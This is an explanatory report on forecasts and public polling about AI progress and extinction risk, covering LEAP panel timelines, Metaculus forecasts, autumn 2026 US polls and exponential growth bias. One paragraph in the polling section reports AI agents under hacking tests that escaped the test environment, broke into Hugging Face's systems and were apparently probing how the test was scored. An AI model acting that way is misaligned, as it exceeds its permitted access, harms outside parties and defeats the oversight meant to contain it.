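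The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their long-range risk estimates were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate, so the organisers could not use accuracy to judge whose estimates of extinction risk to trust, which they had hoped to do.

However, that comparison mixes AI questions with questions about energy and weapons. On the AI questions alone, the experts, who were more worried about AI, were also more accurate. This does not establish that their worry is justified, because the two groups differ in many other ways. For example, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about human extinction from AI is common in that movement. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom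 will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The LEAP panel's date for AGI

In mid-2025 the institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. A separate sample of the public answers the same questions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

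- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than 90% of their colleagues in 2025) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier.

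Assuming that AGI will be developed makes the median date several years earlier. Someone who held the experts' median views would give AGI only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. That happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so their unconditional median would be around 2057.

This is well after 2042, the year AI Impacts reported for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though LEAP's panel answered more than a year later and LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. Part of the reason may be that LEAP asks about "every" non-physical occupation, which could make people think of the hardest job to automate, as the AI Impacts question about all occupations seems to do. LEAP's machine must also be on sale, and most of a panel of experts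 must agree that it qualifies, so a system could exist for years before it met both conditions.

An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panel members would choose each description as the best match. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 20% for "rapid" if they expect a fifth of the panel to choose it wrongly, so the answer doesn't give their probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) also objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected less progress had no suitable answer.

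The AGI question avoids the first mistake because forecasters estimate the probability of a single event. That event is majority agreement, so they are predicting opinion about AGI rather than AGI itself.

Panel members have been raising their forecasts of AI's impact. LEAP asked them twice, nine months apart, to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Opinion remains very divided, and Murphy and colleagues calculate that about half of the variation in experts' LEAP forecasts comes from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty.

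### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, published a scorecard in October 2026. He concludes that nearly everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. The table compares LEAP forecasts with outcomes. The time horizon figures come from the institute, and the rest come from Todd. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

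| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | most people below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | group averages well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
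| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | most people 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts of 32% and 23% were higher than most. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so the $100 billion is a yearly rate, not money the companies had already received.

On FrontierMath, his figure of 40% for the end of 2025 agrees with the 40.7% in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On the 80% time horizon, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, which beats the public's median but falls just short of the other two groups' medians. His statement that AI had already reached the 3 hours most people expected is therefore slightly too harsh. Naam gives about four hours for the same model, which would beat all three medians. The forecasters were still much too cautious, because the best measured horizon was 1.5 hours when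 the survey opened and most of the growth they expected by December arrived before it closed.

Their longer-range forecasts seem to imply even slower progress. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Reaching eight hours from 1.5 takes 2.4 doublings. If each date means the middle of the year, the experts were forecasting a doubling about every 21 months and the superforecasters about every 11. METR's long-run trend for the 50% horizon is a doubling every seven months, and the recent trend is faster. Few signs of a slowdown had appeared by then, though the panel may have had good reasons to expect one.

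Todd blames his own errors partly on misreading percentages. When scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Some forecasters predicted AI progress accurately on some benchmarks. Epoch AI examined a separate survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median answers were about right for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. They were too low for computer use (60%, against 72.6%) and for Cybench, a test of hacking (62%, against 82%). The misses were again too low, but these forecasters came far closer on FrontierMath than most LEAP members did.

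### From too slow to too calm

Todd's scorecard is biased towards finding forecasts too low, for a reason unrelated to forecasters' psychology. In October 2026, AI may already have passed the level forecast for the end of the year, but a forecast can't be proved too high until the year is over. Questions that ask when something will happen have a similar bias. Suppose everyone expects ten milestones in 2030, and half arrive in 2026 and half in 2034. Anyone who scores the settled questions in 2027 will find five forecasts that were too late and none that were too early, even though the forecasts were exactly right on average.

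This can't explain everything, because the forecasts for the end of 2025 and the tournament's questions about test scores had already reached their dates. But it is a reason to expect the record to look somewhat less one-sided as more dates pass. For instance, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Forecasts about tests like MATH and FrontierMath can also be scored within a year or two, while AI's effects on the economy take longer to appear. Most forecasters have been right about those effects so far. Todd says he and most others expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. A forecaster who was badly wrong about mathematics tests but right about jobs has a mixed record, and most people care more about jobs than about test scores.

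The leaders of AI companies made the opposite error, expecting progress too soon. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of LEAP forecasts predicted much slower progress than these leaders did when they warned of imminent superintelligence. Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic, because what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. That error is small for a six-month prediction, but the upper end is three times as long as predicted. At that ratio, superintelligence promised in three years would take nine.

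Even if forecasters do expect AI to improve too slowly, that error may have little effect on their estimates of the danger. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics already gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, but only a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe. If a single person held both views, and powerful AI were the only route to the catastrophe, they would put the risk given powerful AI at 0.12/0.9, or about 0.13%. Convincing them that powerful AI was certain to arrive by 2100 would therefore raise their estimate of the risk by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The same calculation for the concerned group gives a risk of about 23% given powerful AI.

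Speed could still matter at a later stage. The sceptics didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450. If that date is centuries too late, some of the 30% chance they gave to terrible outcomes over the next thousand years might fall in this century. We can't judge whether it is too late from Olympiad medals and test scores, which show how soon AI reaches the human level in particular subjects, not how much power it would gain afterwards.

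A survey after the 2022 tournament found a stronger link, but this may come partly or wholly from the wording of the question. Superforecasters who had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% raised their estimate to 1% when told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, and AI experts went from 2% to 6%. Hadshar says that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate. But the later question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to be the cause, and in the main tournament the median estimates for extinction from all causes were already 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts.

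LEAP's superforecasters are a more recent example of people who expect more from AI without becoming gloomy about it. Between 2025 and 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's impact more than the experts did, yet 69.8% of them expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. That question was about the overall effect, so a forecaster could answer "very positive" and still think there was a 5% chance that AI would kill everyone.

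## What the public says about the danger

Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, concluded in 2023 that both experts and non-experts saw AI as the greatest existential risk. He also found that estimates of the danger from AI were rising faster than those for nuclear war or climate change. He had little evidence about the general public, but in the autumn of 2026 several pollsters asked thousands of Americans whether AI might destroy humanity.

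### Forecasts on Metaculus after ChatGPT

Much of Mandel's evidence came from Metaculus, where volunteers forecast future events and build a reputation for accuracy. He compared forecasts from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with those from 20 July 2023.

| Question | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a machine matches human intelligence by 2040 | 60% | 92% |
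| Date of an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century | July 2050 | August 2038 |
| Chance that someone solves the alignment problem before a weak form of AGI exists | 10% | 5% |

The test for matching human intelligence is much easier to pass than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A machine has to beat at least two of three graduate students from elite universities, in physics, mathematics and computer science, on a two-hour exam. Mandel expected a stricter test to produce a lower figure.

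A rise from 60% to 92% changes the odds from 1.5:1 to 11.5:1. That is reasonable only if the events of those months were nearly eight times as likely if a machine will pass the exam by 2040 as if none will. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could answer written questions on almost any subject, so the jump is defensible for an exam of this kind.

Metaculus asked forecasters when an AI catastrophe would happen if there was one this century. The predicted date moved 12 years closer, but that doesn't mean forecasters came to think a catastrophe more likely. Some of the change may also be due to new forecasters, since only 93 people had answered at the start and 121 by the end.

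Mandel compared the dangers using five other questions. In each, respondents estimated the chance that a particular danger would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened.

| Cause | Chance that it would be to blame | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 41% | 291 |
| Nuclear war | 33% | 207 |
| Biotechnology | 27% | 196 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 5% | 228 |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 160 |

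These figures can add up to 109% because Metaculus asked the questions separately and different numbers of people answered each. Some overlap is also legitimate, since a virus that an AI designed might count under both AI and biotechnology. If every catastrophe had exactly one cause, the total should be below 100%, to leave room for an asteroid or a natural pandemic. Dividing every figure by 1.09 gives AI 38% and nuclear war 30%, and doesn't change their order.

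A person's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is AI's share of the blame multiplied by the chance they give any global catastrophe. Someone who gives a global catastrophe a 10% chance and blames AI in 41% of cases puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 4%. If they give a global catastrophe only a 1% chance, that risk falls to about 0.4%. Less concern about other dangers probably doesn't explain the rise in AI's share, because the nuclear forecasts changed much less over the same period, even with a war in Ukraine.

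People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and those who choose one about AI catastrophe are probably more interested in AI than most. With only a few hundred such respondents, AI's eight-point lead over nuclear war is not reliable. Its lead over climate change, 41% to 5%, is far too large for self-selection to be the likely explanation.

Mandel's evidence on non-experts is a survey of 912 college graduates, who put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put it at 3%. He contrasts this similarity with views on nuclear power, which the public has long considered much more dangerous than experts do. However, college graduates don't represent the whole public. Mandel also accepts that both the graduates and the AI experts might be overestimating the risk.

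### Polls on human survival in autumn 2026

By September 2026, Americans had heard a good deal about AI systems misbehaving. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and on the 12th its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing down.

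The next day, the London firm Public First began an online poll for Politico, asking 2,064 adults about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% chose "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to a news agency report in Al-Ahed News, *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

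The most recent of these polls, for ABC News and the Washington Post, also has the soundest sample, because Ipsos recruits its panel at random instead of letting people sign up. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of adults saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Strong answer | Including the middle answer |
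| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 37% "almost certain" or significant risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | 38% very concerned | 73% |
| ABC News and Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 33% high risk | not reported |

About a third of Americans gave a strong answer in each poll, despite differences in wording. The large majorities in the headlines also include people who answered "moderate" or "somewhat". Which answers count as strong is partly a matter of choice, since counting only "almost certain" would cut Politico's figure from 37% to 17%.

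Still, people worried more about other things AI might do. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but more respondents worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

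These fears don't seem to come from trust in the people issuing the warnings. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed that AI could kill humanity, while 26% suspected the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These views are compatible, because leaders who keep building a product they think might kill everyone give the public little reason to trust them.

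### Whether the summer changed people's minds

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack and the warnings from Anthropic frightened the public, because Quinnipiac does not seem to have asked its question about human survival before then. It did ask earlier whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points since April 2025, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). In September, 53% did.

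The big rise therefore came before the summer. The two-point fall is well within the margin of error for the difference between two polls this size, which is almost five points. Reuters and Ipsos also repeated a question, and the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That is the highest since they began asking in March, but with 1,277 respondents in the latest poll, a three-point change could be due to chance.

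Neither question is about extinction. Someone can come to think that AI might wipe out humanity while still finding it useful for writing emails, so fear of extinction could have risen sharply without changing either figure. Politico also polled people during a week of unusually alarming news. The October figure of 33% suggests that strong concern remained a month later, but it comes from a different question, so it can't show whether concern had fallen.

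*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of a random panel of Americans in February 2024 and February 2025. Both times, people thought less well of AI scientists than of scientists in general, especially on whether their work avoids unintended consequences. In 2025, AI scientists scored 2.33 on this and scientists in general scored 2.85, on a five-point scale where higher is better. Views of AI scientists did not change significantly between the surveys.

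Political ideology explained only 2% of the variation in public views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 31% for climate scientists in 2023. By October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. President Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax, which may have contributed to the gap. But in the Politico poll, 17% of both Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters chose the most extreme answer, "almost certain", according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). If the parties move further apart, answers about extinction will become harder to interpret, because some people will be expressing party loyalty rather than their judgement about AI.

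### How the form of a question changes the answer

Press accounts of the Politico poll differ on what its respondents believe. The Blaze writes that 17% think AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary, that 63% think AI "could destroy humanity one day". A person can be almost certain that AI could do this, as nuclear weapons could, without expecting it to happen. Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", is weaker still. Even a very small chance would make that statement true, and a sensible person might be very concerned about a very small chance of extinction.

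Support for a halt also depends on the choices people get. Politico offered two options, and 48% said AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said development should continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many of those who choose a pause over full speed probably want something in between. In the CBS News poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down unless China slowed down too.

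These polls on survival did not ask for a probability. One person may tick "moderate" for a 3% chance, because 3% is a lot when everyone might die, and another may tick it for 40%. Asking for numbers creates a worse problem, because the answers can depend heavily on the format. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered people's estimates about a millionfold.

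A reduction that large would lower the college graduates' 2% to 1 in 50 million. With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 160 million lives, which would justify an enormous effort to reduce that risk. A chance of 1 in 50 million is an expected loss of 160 lives, fewer than many single plane crashes have killed.

People with a settled estimate would give much the same answer in percentages as in odds, but most respondents probably had no such estimate. When asked for a percentage, people naturally write 1% or 2% to mean "very unlikely", as few think of writing 0.00001%. Odds may remind them of lotteries and lightning strikes, where the numbers run into the millions. Neither format is obviously right. It might be better to ask people whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than each of several familiar events, and to narrow the answer down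 from there.

This undermines Mandel's finding that experts and non-experts converge. The graduates' answer is close to the experts' 3% when given as a percentage, but might be less than a millionth of that when given as odds. Nobody knows how far the experts' own figure would fall if they also answered in odds. Whether the public appears to roughly agree with the experts or hardly believe in the danger therefore depends on the answer format.

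The form matters less for people with strong views. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity is unlikely to write 1 in 50 million on any form. If a sixth of the public gave extinction a 90% chance, the average estimate would be at least 15% even if everyone else answered zero. The median, however, can fall sharply even when a worried minority's views don't change.

### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

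Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They published their hypotheses before collecting the data.

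Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone or politics. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

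The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, people instead rated AI as slightly more capable of causing them. In the second, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support, though the drop was just short of significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, rated impact rose by 0.11 points, which was well within chance.

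Judging by the size of that rise and its p-value, the true effect in the third experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A strong distraction effect is therefore unlikely, at least right after people read a few headlines, though years of coverage might have a larger effect. Ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because a person can rate both dangers higher without having to choose between them, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and governments have limited budgets. So even if readers can worry about both dangers, the critics may still be right that one distracts editors and ministers from the other.

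Participants in every group rated existential catastrophe as less likely than immediate harms. The autumn 2026 polls suggest the same, so two more years of warnings do not seem to have distracted people from everyday harms. A lower likelihood rating is reasonable because some of the immediate harms had already happened and the question covered only ten years.

Participants rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if it happened, as about as large as that of the immediate harms. They may not grasp how much worse extinction would be than a rise in unemployment, or the rating scale may have left them too little room to show the difference. Someone who had already given mass job losses a 9 could rate extinction only one point higher.

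### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Polls about AI prompt people to think about it, so a survey that ranks AI against other concerns is a better guide to how much priority they give it. In the spring of 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, AI entered the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's regular survey of American fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. The other AI fears that Marketplace mentions are about the environment, work and personal relationships, not human extinction.

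AI mattered much less to people as a reason to vote. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, Hartig (2026) reports that the economy was the top issue for voters of both parties in a Pew Research Center poll. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran topped Gallup's list, according to Saad (2026) in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

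People can have strong views on AI and still vote on other issues. In an AP-NORC poll in early October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the midterm elections on 3 November, 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as their top issue, 26% named democratic norms and 13% named immigration, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026). That leaves 13% for all other issues, including AI, and for people who gave no answer.

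Data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI, brought AI into the campaign. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% of registered voters called limiting their construction very important or the most important issue. Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities did not want one built nearby. In a March Quinnipiac poll, opponents' main reasons were electricity costs, water use and noise.

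Some of this opposition may come from worry about AI itself. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were also more likely to oppose a data centre in their area, and blocking data centres is one of the few ways an ordinary voter can slow AI down. But people may also oppose data centres because they don't want higher electricity bills. Without a survey question that separates the two motives, votes against data centres are poor evidence that people fear for human survival.

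A low ranking doesn't prove that voters underweight the risk, either. A vote can only reduce a danger if the candidates would handle it differently, and in the ABC News and Washington Post poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. A voter who is terrified of superintelligence but sees no difference between the candidates on it could sensibly vote on another issue, such as petrol prices. Questions about a single top issue also leave out the issues people rank second or third.

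Support for regulation is much higher than one would expect from AI's rank as an election issue. In September, 86% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. However, people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and the question did not mention higher taxes or a later cure for a disease.

The 17% who chose "almost certain" in the Politico poll would be the best group in which to test for underweighting. If they do expect AI to destroy humanity, that should affect how they vote, what they give money to and perhaps how they save for retirement. If it affects none of these, they may be failing to act on their belief, or they may never have held it as literally as their answer suggests. The published results don't show whether or how they voted.

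## Misjudging exponential growth

People might give AI too little weight because they misjudge how fast it is improving. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. An investment that grows by 7% a year for ten years gains 97% in total, because each year's growth also applies to the growth of earlier years, but many people say it gains about 70%. The error is much larger when growth is faster, and on recent estimates METR's time horizon for AI has been growing about eightfold a year.

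### Extending a series of numbers

Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published the classic experiment in 1975. In their best-known task, people saw a pollution index for five years in a row (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and intuitively predicted its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 if the trend continued.

Most people's answers were far lower. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a follow-up from 1977, describe the pattern with a formula. If the true series is

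y = e^(bx)

people extend it as if it were

y = (α × e^(βb))^x

where b is the growth rate, β is the share of that rate people take into account, and α raises or lowers their guesses whatever the growth rate. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution series b is 1. Someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 therefore multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and ends up at about 400, less than 2% of the right answer. From a graph, the same person would predict about 180.

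Knowing mathematics doesn't protect people much from this bias. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, it appears even in people with an advanced mathematical education. This is not very surprising, because the classic task asks for a quick guess, and mathematical skill doesn't help people who don't do the calculation. In the 1975 study, experience with growth processes mainly raised α, which means that experienced people gave larger estimates in general but were hardly more sensitive to how fast a series was growing.

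These exact figures may be unreliable. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and describes it as an example of experienced researchers underestimating exponential growth themselves. But the basic finding doesn't depend on that study. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. They were accurate with straight lines but often underestimated exponential curves.

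Psychologists disagree about how people predict exponential growth. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argues that they fit a polynomial such as y = x², rather than an exponential with too low a rate. Either way, their predictions fall further below the actual values the longer the growth continues.

Showing people more of the series doesn't help, as Wagenaar and Timmers reported in their next paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. Inverting the series works better, for instance by showing the shrinking area of land per person instead of the growing population. Timmers and Wagenaar gave falling series to 35 students in Utrecht, with 30 seconds for each. Among those who predicted a future value, the median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter extended the series about correctly. The worst quarter gained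 little. A falling series is easier because most of the change has already happened in the part people see, and the rest has to fit between the last number and zero.

### Loans, savings and confidence

The bias also seems to affect decisions about money. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked Americans how much they would repay in total if they bought something for $1,000 and paid in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%. The true rate is about 35% a year, because the borrower pays back some of the $1,000 every month, so owes only about half of it on average.

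Households that misjudged exponential growth more borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences between them. These households also benefited more from financial advice. This is a correlation, so some unmeasured trait, such as a dislike of paperwork, could cause both the errors and the debt.

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and still found substantial bias. About a third of participants seemed to ignore compounding completely. A simple graphical aid made no difference.

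People also don't realise how badly they judge exponential growth. In a laboratory experiment for *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (2016), Levy and Tasoff found that participants overestimated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet. This could explain why few people pay for help. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019) reports that the amount participants would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much it would improve their answers. If the same is true of AI, people who badly misjudge the pace of progress will see no reason to check their estimates.

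### COVID-19 and support for distancing

The paper most relevant to danger is *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies with American participants in the second half of March 2020, when reported coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling every three days.

In the first study, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days. On average, their guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this difference with President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus, which suggests that the errors came partly from what people had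 heard, not only from poor intuition about growth.

A participant who hadn't followed the news could produce much the same line by picking one plausible number and raising it a little each day. Those estimates would be too high at the start and too low at the end. The first study can't distinguish this ignorance from exponential growth bias.

To test a correction, the second study had half the participants first read three sentences saying that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the control group's, though still not enough, and they supported social distancing more (p = 0.019). But the sentences also gave them a new and alarming fact about the virus, and that fact, rather than a better grasp of growth, may explain their greater support.

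The third study avoided this problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. One group then predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead directly, while the other first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 2.7 times as high, even though both groups had the same information. The second group also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024), and a statistical analysis suggested that its higher estimates accounted for the extra support.

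The effect on support is less certain. Both p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but not far below it. The article also doesn't report how large the increase in support was, so it could have been too small to matter to a government.

Studies in Germany support the same conclusion. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports that a short educational message reduced exponential growth bias and raised approval of social distancing. *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020) also found that people with a stronger bias were more optimistic about the economy and their own finances.

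However, people can take a danger seriously without understanding how fast it is growing. In a survey of young Germans, *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, 39% strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth. Yet more than 80% of respondents called breaking distancing rules unacceptable in two of the three cases described, and 49% did in the third.

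### The same error with AI's time horizon

Suppose the best AI system has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, and this horizon doubles every four months. Someone who extrapolates linearly sees it rise by 12 hours in the first four months and expects the same increase every four months after that.

| Months from now | Doubling every four months | Adding 12 hours every four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
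| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 8 | 48 | 36 |
| 12 | 96 | 48 |
| 16 | 192 | 60 |
| 20 | 384 | 72 |
| 24 | 768 | 84 |

After two years, the straight-line forecast is too low by a factor of nine. It predicts AI that can do about two weeks of full-time work on its own, while doubling gives more than four months. For most of the first year, the two forecasts are close enough that a person could easily attribute the difference to chance. The 1975 formula would give an even lower forecast than the straight line. With a β of 0.20 and an α of 1, it reduces a 64-fold increase to 2.3-fold, so the person would predict 28 hours of work.

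The remedies from the experiments are easy to adapt. Filling in the middle column of the table uses the method of intermediate steps from the third COVID study. For a falling series, one can start with a project of 768 hours, 64 times as long as the horizon. Each time the horizon doubles, that ratio halves, to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Most people can see that a series beginning 64, 32, 16 will soon reach 1.

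A logarithmic scale might help too. It gives every doubling the same height on a chart, so exponential growth becomes a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* suggests that people could then extend it by eye, which they do well with straight lines. But a reader who ignores the axis labels may mistake rapid growth for slow, steady progress.

### Whether the bias explains views of AI

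The experiments so far concern pollution, loans and a virus, so applying them to AI is an inference. A direct test would give people the 12-hour horizon and the four-month doubling time, tell them to assume that the trend continues, and ask for the horizon in two years. Anyone who answered 100 hours would have underestimated the growth. Researchers could then lead a randomly chosen half through the intermediate steps and see whether they became more worried about AI, or more willing to slow it down, than the others.

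Ordinary forecasts can't show this as clearly. The LEAP experts' low forecasts of time horizons, for example, may have come from poor intuition about doubling or from a considered view that the doubling wouldn't last.

The bias also requires people to see the growing quantity. In March 2020, COVID-19 case numbers were in the news every day, whereas most people have probably never seen a chart of AI time horizons. They judge AI by the chatbot on their phone, and someone who uses it to write emails may notice no difference between a model with a two-hour horizon and one with a 12-hour horizon. They may expect slow progress because they have seen little change, rather than because they extrapolated a trend incorrectly. Teaching them about compound growth wouldn't correct that, but showing them what the newest systems can do might.

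Those who do follow AI often see test scores in percentages, which are misleading in a different way. Suppose a score starts at 1% and doubles every six months, to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. In the first year and a half it gains only seven points, and AI still seems to have almost no hope of doing well on the test. In the next year and a half it gains 56 points, which looks like a sudden breakthrough.

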